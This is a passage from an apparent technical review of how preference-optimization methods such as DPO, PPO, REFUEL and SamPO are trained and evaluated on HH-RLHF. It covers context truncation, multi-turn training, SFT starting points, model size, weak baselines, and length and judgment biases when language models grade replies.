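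The prompt is 432 tokens long, and the longer reply brings the total to 522, which is over the 512-token limit. The code therefore cuts the allergy and keeps only the last 256 tokens of the prompt, which contain the final 54 tokens of the menu, the exchange about timing and the dessert question. If the description of the cake had been ten tokens shorter, the whole conversation would have fit. Keeping the first 256 tokens instead would have lost the dessert question, because they end just after the question about timing.

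The model now trains on a pair in which the reply with pears is preferred to the one with almond cake for no visible reason. The pair may just be noise or, worse, the model may learn from some other difference between the replies, such as the preferred one being shorter.

The Bradley-Terry model can illustrate how much truncation changes the scores. Suppose 95% of people cooking for a friend with a nut allergy would choose pears over almond cake, but only 40% of everyone else would. When the allergy is included in the text, the ideal score for the pears is 2.9 points above the score for the cake. Now suppose one in ten people has mentioned an allergy, but truncation makes the two groups look identical. The overall share choosing pears is then $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.40 = 45.5\%$, so the ideal score for the pears is 0.2 points below the score for the cake. A model that fits the truncated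 data perfectly would therefore score the almond cake higher, even for people who had mentioned a nut allergy.

### Different things called "single-turn"

According to Gao and colleagues, researchers usually apply DPO and similar methods to HH-RLHF by converting the dataset to a single-turn format. The whole dialogue history, except for anything lost to truncation, becomes the prompt, and the model trains only on the last reply. Rafailov and colleagues trained this way.

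A more drastic conversion deletes the history and keeps only the last human message and its two replies. In the invented example, the prompt would be only the 12-token question about dessert. That question makes sense by itself, but many others don't. In a real HH-RLHF dialogue quoted by Gao and colleagues, a person asks for pranks to play on a classmate and follows up with "i guess a specific one". Without the first message, nobody could tell which reply is better.

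Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and test only on dialogues with a single exchange, as the DPO paper did. The 2025 paper on KL penalty control does the same, citing the DPO paper as its model. But in Gao and colleagues' filtered version of the training data, only 31.4% of dialogues have a single exchange, while 28.7% have two, 25.0% have three, and the remaining 15% have four or five. The usual win rate therefore doesn't directly measure performance on the longer dialogues that make up over two thirds of the training set.

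### REFUEL: training on whole conversations

Gao and colleagues set out to fix a weakness that single-turn training has even when the model sees the full history. Every history in HH-RLHF contains replies by Anthropic's models, but when someone chats with the newly trained model, the history contains that model's own replies, including its mistakes. The model was not trained to continue from those. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift. It is probably worst in the red-teaming dialogues, where workers continued from the more harmful reply.

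Gao and colleagues' method is called REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future". One round of training works like this:

1. The current model holds a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. At that turn, it writes two different replies.
3. It continues both conversations to the end.
4. A reward model scores each complete conversation.
5. The model's parameters change so that the two replies' log-probabilities reflect the difference between the scores.

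REFUEL does not need the reward model to score individual turns. Since both conversations are identical up to the two replies, the difference between their final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better the conversation turns out with one reply than with the other. REFUEL can therefore reward a clarifying question, for example, which may look unhelpful as a reply but lead to a better conversation.

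Let $s$ be the history at the chosen turn, $y$ and $y'$ the two replies, and $R$ and $R'$ the final scores of the conversations they lead to. As in DPO, let $\Delta(y)$ be the change in a reply's log-probability, now measured from the model $\pi_t$ at the start of the round: $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) - \log \pi_t(y \mid s)$. The loss is

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[\Delta(y) - \Delta(y')\big] - \big[R - R'\big]\Big)^2$$

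where $\eta$ sets how strongly the model reacts to a difference in score. Say $\eta = 1$ and the conversations score 4.0 and 2.5. If the first reply's log-probability has risen by 0.5 and the second's has fallen by 0.4, the gap is 0.9 and the loss is $(0.9 - 1.5)^2 = 0.36$. The loss reaches zero at a gap of exactly 1.5 and rises again beyond it. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

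For the HH-RLHF experiment, Gao and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The user messages came from the dataset in their original order, regardless of the model's replies. This is somewhat artificial, since a follow-up question may no longer fit the answer before it. An existing reward model supplied the scores, so this training did not use the preference labels. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's entire dialogues with those of the original Llama model on 500 test cases.

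The baselines make it possible to separate two changes: whether the model continues from its own earlier replies or the dataset's, and whether it trains on the last reply only or on any turn. These are the win rates for REFUEL and for three versions of REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same kind of loss:

| Earlier replies come from | Trained on last reply only | Trained on any turn |
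|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| The model itself | 80.2% | 82.8% (REFUEL) |

Each change has little effect alone, and together they raise the win rate by about 3 points over the standard approach. With 500 test dialogues, however, a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so this lead could easily be chance. The experiment also leaves out ordinary DPO on the dataset's own pairs, so it doesn't show how much worse the usual HH-RLHF recipe performs because it trains on single turns.

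The evidence from another dataset is stronger. On UltraInteract, which consists largely of reasoning tasks, a larger Llama model played the user and reacted to what the trained model had actually written. Gao and colleagues measured the win rate against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each of five turns:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last reply only, existing replies | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
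| REBEL, last reply only, dataset's histories | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

REBEL leads on the first turn but is 10 points behind REFUEL by the fifth. REBEL would have looked like the better method in a test restricted to the first exchange, like the one in the DPO paper. Gao and colleagues did not report win rates by turn on HH-RLHF, citing the varying length of the dialogues, so it is unknown whether the same reversal happens there.

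### The case for short contexts

The most obvious advantage of shortening dialogues is that training takes less compute. A batch of 64 pairs in the 2023 DPO experiment contains 128 sequences of at most 512 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in total. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training with a limit of about 64,000 tokens per sequence, in which the developers dropped longer pairs and padded the rest to the full length. Each sequence there has about as many tokens as the entire 2023 batch. Training on whole conversations also takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate text throughout. REFUEL's HH-RLHF run took two days on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours, compared with about 17 chip-hours on older chips for SFT and DPO with the smaller Pythia-2.8B.

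Most HH-RLHF dialogues fit within the 512-token limit. Samples average about 225 tokens, so at most 44% can exceed the limit, and the true share is probably much lower. If the weak-labeling paper started from the base subsets, its filter implies that about 18% of those samples are too long.

Short contexts also simplify comparisons. When the test consists of single exchanges, every model answers the same question, and researchers don't have to choose whose earlier replies to include in the history. Comparing two losses on the same truncated training data is generally fair, unless one method is designed to cope with mislabeled pairs, as the filter in *β-DPO* is. Truncation creates pairs whose labels no longer make sense, so such a method may gain more on truncated data than it would on complete dialogues.

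The overall harm from truncation is harder to estimate. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of cutting replies and found that the differences between preferred and rejected replies are often concentrated in the early tokens. This suggests that losing the end of a reply does little harm, and it rarely happens in HH-RLHF, where replies average 70 tokens. But the result doesn't extend to the dialogue history, which the DPO code cuts from the beginning. Gao and colleagues varied who wrote the history, but not how much of it the model could see. A relatively inexpensive experiment could measure the effect of cutting the history by training Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF twice, with and without the 256-token limit on prompts, and comparing the two models on long dialogues.

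## Small models, supervised starting points and weak baselines

Many HH-RLHF experiments start from Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no chat training, so it may continue past its own reply and write the person's next message. SFT on the chosen replies has to teach it the dialogue format (give one reply, then stop) as well as the tone and content of a good answer. Evaluations usually compare the model's replies with the chosen replies in the test set, so to score well it has to improve on the kind of text it learned from.

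### What SFT on the chosen replies does to the comparison

A model that imitated the chosen replies perfectly would win half its comparisons against them, so a 50% win rate is roughly the best that SFT can achieve. Sampling at a low temperature may raise the rate slightly by leaving out some of the blunders in those replies. Xu, Hu and colleagues measured a win rate of 46.2% for Pythia-2.8B after SFT alone, which is fairly close to 50%.

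Running SFT on the chosen reply from every preference pair can hide differences between methods, because DPO and its rivals can then add only what they learn from the rejected reply and the comparison. After SFT on unrelated text, the same methods would also learn from the chosen replies, and their gains over the starting point would look larger. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) expected the same in their own experiments, where SFT also used preferred replies.

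Starting from a supervised model can also enlarge the differences between methods. Some losses keep raising the probability of chosen replies, which amounts to more SFT, while DPO often lets that probability fall. If the SFT stage was too short, a method of the first kind gains from the additional SFT. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran SFT for two passes over the data, while *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) used one. An SFT baseline trained for as long as SFT and the new method combined would show how much of a gain comes from the extra training.

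How much does a preference method depend on its starting model? Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested this on two other tasks. SafeRLHF is a preference dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and APPS is a set of programming problems. On each, they ran DPO and PPO once from a model without SFT on the task's own data and once from a model with it:

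| Task and measure | Method | Without SFT on the task | With SFT on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, share of safe replies | DPO | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe replies | PPO | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| APPS, problems solved within five attempts | DPO | 0.24% | 12.8% |
| APPS, problems solved within five attempts | PPO | 13.8% | 15.1% |

DPO depends on the starting model far more than PPO does. If the same holds for HH-RLHF, the usual recipe of SFT on the chosen replies gives DPO favorable conditions.

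A toy example from the same paper helps to explain the difference. Suppose a model has only three possible replies, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the data consist of a single pair in which A beats B. If the trained model gives A the probability $a$ and B the probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This is at its minimum whenever $b = 0$. A model that always answers A reaches the minimum, and so does one that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, even though C was never compared with anything. PPO can't produce the second model, because its drift penalty is infinite for any reply the reference model never writes. Real training stops well before the minimum, so the example shows a risk rather than a typical outcome. HH-RLHF contains only replies by Anthropic's models. SFT on the chosen ones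 brings Pythia's own replies closer to that text, which probably leaves DPO less room to shift probability onto replies the data doesn't cover.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out a related problem with datasets that, like HH-RLHF, have one label per pair. Suppose 70% of people would prefer one reply in a pair. If the data contained many votes on that pair, the DPO loss would be lowest where the model's implied preference is also 70%. This takes a margin of about 8.5 at β = 0.1 and 1.7 at β = 0.5, so β would set how far the model moves from the reference model. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever β is, and the exact minimum doesn't depend on the reference model.

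In practice, a DPO model therefore stays close to its SFT model largely because training stops after a few thousand small updates. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit how far it moves, since the same parameters have to fit them all. Because DPO changes the model so little, starting from a weak SFT model still hurts the final result.

### The case for small models

The most obvious advantage of small models is that they take less compute to train. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) tested a method that trains a reward model and a language model at the same time. Because this takes a lot of compute, the experiments mainly used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model. Smaller runs are also easier to repeat, which matters when methods differ by a few points.

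Small base models also make effects easier to trace. If a chat model refuses a dangerous request after training on HH-RLHF, it may have learned to refuse from its developer's safety training. Pythia had no such training, so if it starts refusing, the experiment is almost certainly the cause. In the same 2024 study, for example, researchers trained only on 10,000 chosen replies from HH-RLHF and held out the rejected ones to measure the probability the model assigned to replies outside its training data.

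Such a check works only if the model hasn't already been trained on the dataset. Pythia's training text dates from 2020 or earlier, before HH-RLHF existed, but a newer base model may well have been trained on a copy from the web.

The drawback is that Pythia-2.8B is weak even for imitating the replies it is trained on, most of which came from models with 52 billion parameters, nearly 19 times as many. A stronger starting model beats the chosen replies more often. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 preferred its replies in 55 cases out of 100 and the chosen replies in 24, with 21 ties. In *β-DPO*, Pythia-2.8B trained the same way beat the chosen replies only 51.5% of the time.

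### Do differences between methods depend on size?

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared methods on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained on a mix of HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets. All runs used the same configuration except for method-specific settings, and GPT-4 compared each model's replies with held-out replies of the kind used as SFT targets. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training added virtually nothing to SFT. The differences between methods became statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

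One of the methods was a drastically simplified PPO. It generated no text during training and, instead of using a reward model, assigned +1 to every chosen reply and −1 to every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it fell clearly behind. A study of only the smaller models would have found no advantage in DPO over this cruder method.

In this experiment, only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models reached a 50% win rate. That size threshold doesn't apply to HH-RLHF alone, because people wrote many of the opposing replies in the mixture and the judge also considered conciseness. The finding that differences between methods are harder to see in small models is more likely to apply. *β-DPO* is a counterexample, since its lead over DPO was about as large at 2.8 billion parameters as at 410 million.

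*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* uses HH-RLHF to test the effect of model size, with Pythia models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Its new method is a variant of PPO in which the model continues from a random point in an existing reply instead of always starting at the prompt. Going from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters helped PPO and the new variant more than it helped SFT and DPO. Small models may therefore make PPO in particular look worse than it is.

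The gains from reinforcement learning can shrink at much larger model sizes. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained models of 9 to 200 billion parameters with a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests dropped from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. The experiment used different data and measured reasoning instead of dialogue, so its results can't be combined with those from HH-RLHF to show a single trend across model sizes. They do make it unsafe to assume that a method's lead keeps growing with model size.

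Models also differ in ways unrelated to size. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measures how much DPO changes the likelihood of chosen replies. On HH-RLHF, the change was −11.90 for Pythia-410M, −6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B and −0.06 for LLaMA-7B. The two larger models have about the same number of parameters, but the likelihood fell sharply for Qwen and barely changed for LLaMA. A remedy for falling likelihoods could therefore look essential or pointless depending on which 7-billion-parameter model a group chose. On UltraFeedback, the change for LLaMA-7B was positive, at +1.13.

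Hu, Kong and colleagues found that their method's lead over DPO varied with the model and the measure. The method, EXPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward with a loss that directly penalizes distance from the preference data and the reference model. With Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, two versions of EXPO clearly beat DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rates were nearly equal, at 14.64% for EXPO and 14.62% for DPO. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long replies, EXPO led by 20.32% to 16.71%. Because the test changed along with the model, the near-tie in raw win rates can't be attributed to model size.

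### The PPO baseline in the DPO paper

The 2023 dialogue experiment was not a fair comparison of DPO and PPO. For PPO, Rafailov and colleagues used a ready-made trlX model that never beat Pythia-2.8B, which had no preference training. The PPO model's name, "ppo_hh_pythia-6B", indicates about 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Pythia-2.8B. The most likely explanation for its poor performance is that something went wrong in its training or in how the researchers prompted it.

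The same researchers set up PPO more carefully on their other tasks. For film reviews, they normalized the rewards and tuned PPO's settings, and for summaries, they started PPO and DPO from the same SFT model. They did neither in the dialogue comparison, so the effect of the algorithm can't be separated from the effects of model size and SFT. This is why the experiment needed best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

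Even when PPO and DPO start from the same model, which one wins depends on who runs PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead of PPO on Reddit summaries, about 61% to 57%. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* used the same summarization task, gave both methods the same Pythia-2.8B SFT model and averaged over three runs. PPO won 62.3% of comparisons against human-written summaries and DPO won 52.6%. Pythia-2.8B is evidently large enough for PPO to work, at least on summaries.

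### What happened when researchers tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues were puzzled that DPO was getting the best results on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. They suspected that academic PPO runs were not very good, and HH-RLHF was one of the datasets they used to check.

They trained Llama-2-7B with both algorithms. For DPO, they used β = 0.1 and the usual learning rate, made two passes over the data and reported the best result from several batch sizes. For PPO, they made five passes and kept the version with the highest reward on validation data. They scored replies to the test prompts with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare replies to 100 of these prompts, using the instructions from the DPO paper. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The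 table gives the wins and losses out of each 100 comparisons, and the rest were ties.

| Method | Against the SFT model | Against chosen replies | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 wins, 13 losses | 57 wins, 22 losses | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 54 wins, 13 losses | 55 wins, 27 losses | 0.678 |
| DPO | 53 wins, 16 losses | 55 wins, 24 losses | 0.611 |
| SFT | – | – | 0.532 |
| PRO | 34 wins, 33 losses | 37 wins, 37 losses | 0.529 |
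| RRHF | 29 wins, 34 losses | 28 wins, 39 losses | 0.523 |

PPO clearly beats DPO on reward score, but only narrowly when each is compared with the chosen replies. When GPT-4 compared PPO and DPO directly, it preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times. Human raters preferred PPO by 45 to 29. With 100 prompts, either lead could be due to chance, but both agree with the reward scores. PPO also beat DPO on the paper's other tasks.

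In the scores that *CycleAlign* took from the PRO paper, PPO came last, behind RRHF and PRO. Here PPO comes first among these weaker methods, and RRHF and PRO score slightly below the SFT model. Both comparisons used HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and an OpenAssistant reward model. The complete reversal in order suggests that the quality of a PPO run can matter more than the choice between PPO and its alternatives.

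Iterative DPO trains on replies that the model itself has just written, rather than on the dataset's pairs, and uses a reward model to choose the winners. This closes about 63% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO. Much of DPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come from learning on other models' replies, which every standard HH-RLHF experiment requires. But iterative DPO also adds a reward model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

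To find out what makes PPO work, Xu, Fu and colleagues added three techniques to a basic version with batches of 64. Advantage normalization puts the training signal, which measures how much better a reply did than expected, on a common scale within each batch. Larger batches make each update less noisy. The third technique slowly updates the reference model toward the trained model instead of keeping it frozen.

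| Version | HH-RLHF, reward score | APPS, introductory problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

With CodeLlama-34B, a larger model, PPO either helps or does serious damage on programming problems, depending on whether it uses the three techniques. They make little difference on HH-RLHF, where basic PPO already achieves 94% of the total gain over SFT and scores well above DPO. Their absence is therefore unlikely to explain why the public PPO model failed in 2023. HH-RLHF is also a poor place to test improvements to PPO, because a technique that makes training work on a harder task may add only a hundredth of a point here.

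The penalty for drift, β, matters more. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's reward score from 0.718 to 0.629, close to DPO's level, while DPO's score fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. With no penalty, PPO still scored 0.705. A group that set β a little too high for PPO could easily conclude that the two methods are equally good, and could not detect the mistake from DPO's results.

The choice of training pairs also affects PPO and DPO unequally. When Xu, Fu and colleagues trained on only the "helpful-base" subset of HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO 0.544. DPO's gain over SFT almost disappeared, while PPO's shrank by just under two thirds. Papers that restrict HH-RLHF to its base subsets may therefore be comparing their methods with an unusually weak DPO.

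This study comes closer to equal tuning than most of the HH-RLHF comparisons described so far, since it searched over β for both methods and over batch sizes for DPO. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because PPO got five passes and DPO got two. In the EXPO experiments, DPO ran at the inherited β of 0.1, while the two new losses had coefficients of 0.2 and 0.05. The coefficients mean different things in each loss, so equal numbers would not have been fairer. Hu, Kong and colleagues report that raising the 0.2 coefficient to 0.5 made little difference, which makes it less likely that EXPO owed its lead to careful tuning, but they don't report the same check for DPO.

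### The same setup in 2026

In April 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested Value Gradient Flow with the older setup of Pythia-2.8B, SFT on the chosen replies, and GPT-4 as the judge. The method leaves the SFT model unchanged and improves its replies one at a time. It represents a reply as numbers that the reward model can process, adjusts those numbers in the direction that raises the score, and turns them back into text. It does this for five replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

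| Method | Win rate against chosen replies |
|---|---|
| SFT | 46.2% |
| PPO | 45.5% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 49.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% |
| Value Gradient Flow | 59.0% |

Value Gradient Flow uses extra compute on every answer, so the natural comparison is with best-of-N sampling, which it beats by 10 points. Unlike best-of-N, it can move beyond what the SFT model writes, and the lead suggests that this helps considerably on HH-RLHF, at least when answers are scored by GPT-4.

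The 7.5-point lead over DPO is also meaningful, because 51.5% is a normal result for DPO with this model and exactly matches the figure in *β-DPO*. On Reddit summaries, Xu, Hu and colleagues report 57.3% for PPO and 61.2% for DPO, both very close to the figures in the DPO paper. Either the baselines replicate remarkably well or some of the figures come from earlier work. Their paper describes how they trained the SFT and reward models but gives no settings for PPO or DPO.

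PPO's 45.5% is much harder to take at face value. It is 0.7 points below the SFT model, so reinforcement learning apparently didn't improve the model. Xu, Fu and colleagues' PPO model won 58 comparisons with its own SFT model and lost 13. Their model was larger, but PPO had also worked well with Pythia-2.8B on summaries. The 45.5% run most likely failed, so Value Gradient Flow's 13.5-point lead over it is weak evidence that Value Gradient Flow is better than PPO.

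## Win rates judged by language models

Gaps of a few points between methods also depend on how researchers measure win rates. On HH-RLHF, another language model usually judges the replies, without an answer key. Its verdicts depend on its instructions, the opposing reply and its own biases, as well as on the quality of the model under test.

### From a test dialogue to a percentage

In the usual procedure, which dates from the 2023 DPO experiment, the judge receives the trained model's reply and the baseline reply in random order. Rafailov and colleagues label the replies "Response A" and "Response B" and ask which is "more helpful", and later papers often reuse these instructions. The judge outputs a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, only "A" or "B".

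Randomizing the order of the two replies matters because a judge may favour one position. Suppose it picks the first reply regardless of content in 20% of cases and decides on merit in the rest. A model that would win 60% of comparisons on merit gets a win rate of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58% if the order is random. If its replies always come second, it gets 0.8 × 60 = 48% and appears worse than its opponent.

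The judge can't declare a tie, so two equally good or equally useless replies still produce a winner. Every win also counts the same, whether the better reply was slightly clearer or avoided a dangerous mistake.

### What it takes to beat a chosen reply

The model's reply is usually compared with the dataset's chosen reply, which dates from 2022 or earlier and only had to be preferred to one alternative, so it can be the better of two bad replies. Rafailov and colleagues print four dialogues with GPT-4's verdicts, which give an idea of the quality of the chosen replies.

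In one comparison, a person asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the chosen reply, the assistant isn't sure it can write an essay and asks what the main points are. The DPO model describes the movement with some blunders, such as calling African Americans the dominant racial group in the country at the time. It also offers to write the essay, and it reaches the length limit mid-sentence. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's reply for its detail. Many people would probably agree, but mostly because the chosen reply offers so little.

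In another example, a person wants a billionaire's home address. The chosen reply gives some background about him but no address, and the DPO model refuses on privacy grounds. GPT-4 picked the refusal, citing privacy and the law, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. A model can therefore also raise its "helpfulness" win rate by refusing more often.

In the third dialogue, the user asks "what is 7 plus 2", and the chosen reply is "11". The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 picked 11 and called it accurate. The paper prints an identical explanation for a question about World War II, so the quotation may be a copying slip, but according to the caption GPT-4 did take 11 to be correct. On the World War II question, GPT-4 rightly preferred the chosen reply to a long answer with made-up history. Four hand-picked dialogues can't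 establish an error rate, and current judges are very unlikely to get this sum wrong.

A weak opponent also becomes less informative as models improve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gain in score that raises a win rate from 50% to 60% raises a 90% win rate only to 93%. Detecting the second change takes over three times as many comparisons. The chosen replies are a well-matched opponent for Pythia-2.8B, which wins about half the time, but they are too weak for a recent chat model.

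### How often GPT-4 agrees with people

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human readers, but only on Reddit summaries. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, each compared 25 pairs of summaries. In every pair, one summary came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. GPT-4 judged the same pairs using two prompts, a simple one about which summary better covers the important points and a concise one which added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

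| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 (simple) | Win rate, GPT-4 (concise) | GPT-4 (concise) agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% | 67% | 65% |
| SFT | 43% | 27% | 32% | 79% | – |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 85% | 87% |

Researchers usually justify using GPT-4 as a judge with the result in the DPO row, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The comparison is imprecise because only about 125 of the DPO pairs had two human ratings, which gives the 65% agreement between people a margin of error of about 8 points.

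Chance alone would also produce much of this agreement. Two judges choosing at random, but matching the overall win rates in the table, would agree on 51% of the DPO pairs. They would agree on 75% of the pairs in the last row, because PPO at temperature 1 nearly always loses, so the 85% agreement there is less impressive than it seems.

Matching a single human rater is also a modest standard. If two people agree 65% of the time, a judge that always sided with the majority could agree with individual people up to 77% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 67%.

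A language model that usually agrees with people can still pick the wrong winner. With the simple instructions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of the DPO pairs, slightly more often than with the concise ones. But it gave DPO a win rate of only 47%, which makes PPO the winner, while people preferred DPO 58% of the time. Random disagreements largely cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for one kind of text shifts the win rate. GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues used the concise instructions for their main summarization results.

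Their instructions for dialogue don't mention conciseness. The correction wouldn't transfer directly anyway, because a longer answer to a question is often better.

People compared replies on HH-RLHF in Xu, Fu and colleagues' test of PPO against DPO and in the *CycleAlign* experiment. In both, they preferred the same method as GPT-4, by similar margins. These results are better evidence of how well GPT-4 judges HH-RLHF replies than the summarization study is, but two comparisons can't show how often a judge picks the wrong method when the two are close.

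Using language models as judges also has practical advantages. The 25 volunteers produced about 600 ratings, but telling apart two methods with similar win rates can take more than 4,000, which would require about 170 volunteers at 25 ratings each. A language model can produce that many ratings in an afternoon, and another group can repeat the grading with the same instructions as long as the provider still offers the same version of the model.

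Within one paper, the judge's biases affect every method, so they partly cancel out when researchers compare methods. They don't cancel out if the methods differ in the property the judge is biased about, such as response length, which often varies between preference-optimization methods.

### Long replies, short replies and SamPO

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, try to stop DPO from making models verbose. They cite *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), in which Park, Rafailov and colleagues report that models trained with DPO tend to write replies almost twice as long as those in the data. The standard explanation is that people often prefer the longer of two replies, so the model learns to write more.

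Lu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss itself adds to the problem. A reply's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer reply contributes more terms. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05, in chosen and rejected replies alike, so the model has learned nothing about which is better. If the chosen reply has 120 tokens and the rejected one 40, the log-ratios are 6 and 2. The scaled margin at β = 0.1 is 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513 purely because of length. (If every token had become less probable, length would instead count against the longer reply.)

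The proposed remedy, SamPO, randomly picks as many tokens from the longer reply as the shorter one has and computes the margin from those. In the example, both sums are then 2, so the margin is zero. Park and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that depends on the replies' difference in length.

To test their explanation, Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. The chosen reply was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. DPO's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 with the longer chosen replies and 40.6 with the shorter ones. SamPO raised the latter score to 49.7. Part of what DPO learns from UltraFeedback thus depends on the chosen replies being longer.

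For HH-RLHF, Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and tested it on 256 randomly selected dialogues. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge with the DPO paper's instructions, but compared the model's replies with those of the SFT model rather than with the chosen replies.

| Method | Win rate against the SFT model | Average reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO combined with SFT | 86.1% | 41 |
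| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 |
| Iterative SamPO | 79.1% | 138 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 |
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 69.0% | 246 |
| BCO | 65.9% | 218 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.5% | 254 |
| TDPO | 52.5% | 246 |

(The iterative versions also update the reference model during training. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, and BCO is designed to cope with noisy pairs.)

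The four methods whose replies average under 140 tokens rank highest in the table, and the five whose replies average over 200 rank lowest, which is not what we would expect if GPT-4 simply preferred long replies. SimPO wins 79% of its comparisons with replies of about 15 tokens. In one dialogue where the chosen reply is "I'll give you the links.", SimPO's is just "Sure!". Lu and colleagues consider many of these replies too short to be informative and suspect that the forced choice between two options favours them.

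Another likely explanation is that the DPO model hadn't reliably learned when to stop. The models could write at most 256 tokens, and DPO's replies averaged 250, so at most 11% of them can have been shorter than 200 tokens. Chosen and rejected replies in HH-RLHF average about 70 tokens, so even doubling that length would give only 140.

Combining DPO with SFT further trains the model to end its replies where the chosen replies end, which would explain its short replies and some of its success. It is unclear how much of DPO's surplus text reached the judge, because the two DPO replies printed in the paper are only a few sentences long.

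The table is also a weak test of Park and colleagues' method, which shortened replies by only 4 tokens in this run. The length penalty was probably too small, and a larger one might have done better. TDPO's average length is identical to two decimal places, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

GPT-4's preference for detail appears in one of the two printed dialogues. A person asks what "the 14 words" are, a phrase that usually refers to a white supremacist slogan. Earlier replies in the dialogue attribute an invented quotation to Che Guevara, and the person objects that it has more than 14 words. None of the four models' replies acknowledges this. GPT-4 gave first place to a reply that adds more background about Guevara and the supposed quotation, and last place to a vague sentence about freedom and democracy. In the other dialogue, it ranked the two shorter replies above the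 two longer ones.

Length can therefore help or hurt a method on HH-RLHF, depending on the prompt, the opponent and whether the model stops once its answer is complete. A win rate is much easier to interpret alongside the average length of both models' replies. Lu and colleagues report this length for every method they trained, but not for the SFT model they used as the opponent.

### Different questions, opponents and scores

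Hu and colleagues point out that the DPO paper tested only helpfulness, although HH-RLHF also covers harmlessness. To evaluate EXPO, they had GPT-4o decide which of two replies was "more helpful and harmless". They told it to consider accuracy, bias, potential for harm and clarity, and to ignore length and writing style. As in the DPO paper, the model's reply was compared with the dataset's chosen reply, in random order.

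This question fits the dataset better, but the results are harder to interpret. The instructions don't specify how to weigh usefulness against caution, so the balance depends on the judge. A higher win rate could come from better answers or more refusals. Hu and colleagues also don't test whether GPT-4o ignores length when asked to.

Their text-generation settings also differ from those of other papers. One of them, a repetition penalty, lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. This could improve the win rate of a small model that tends to repeat itself, without any change in training.

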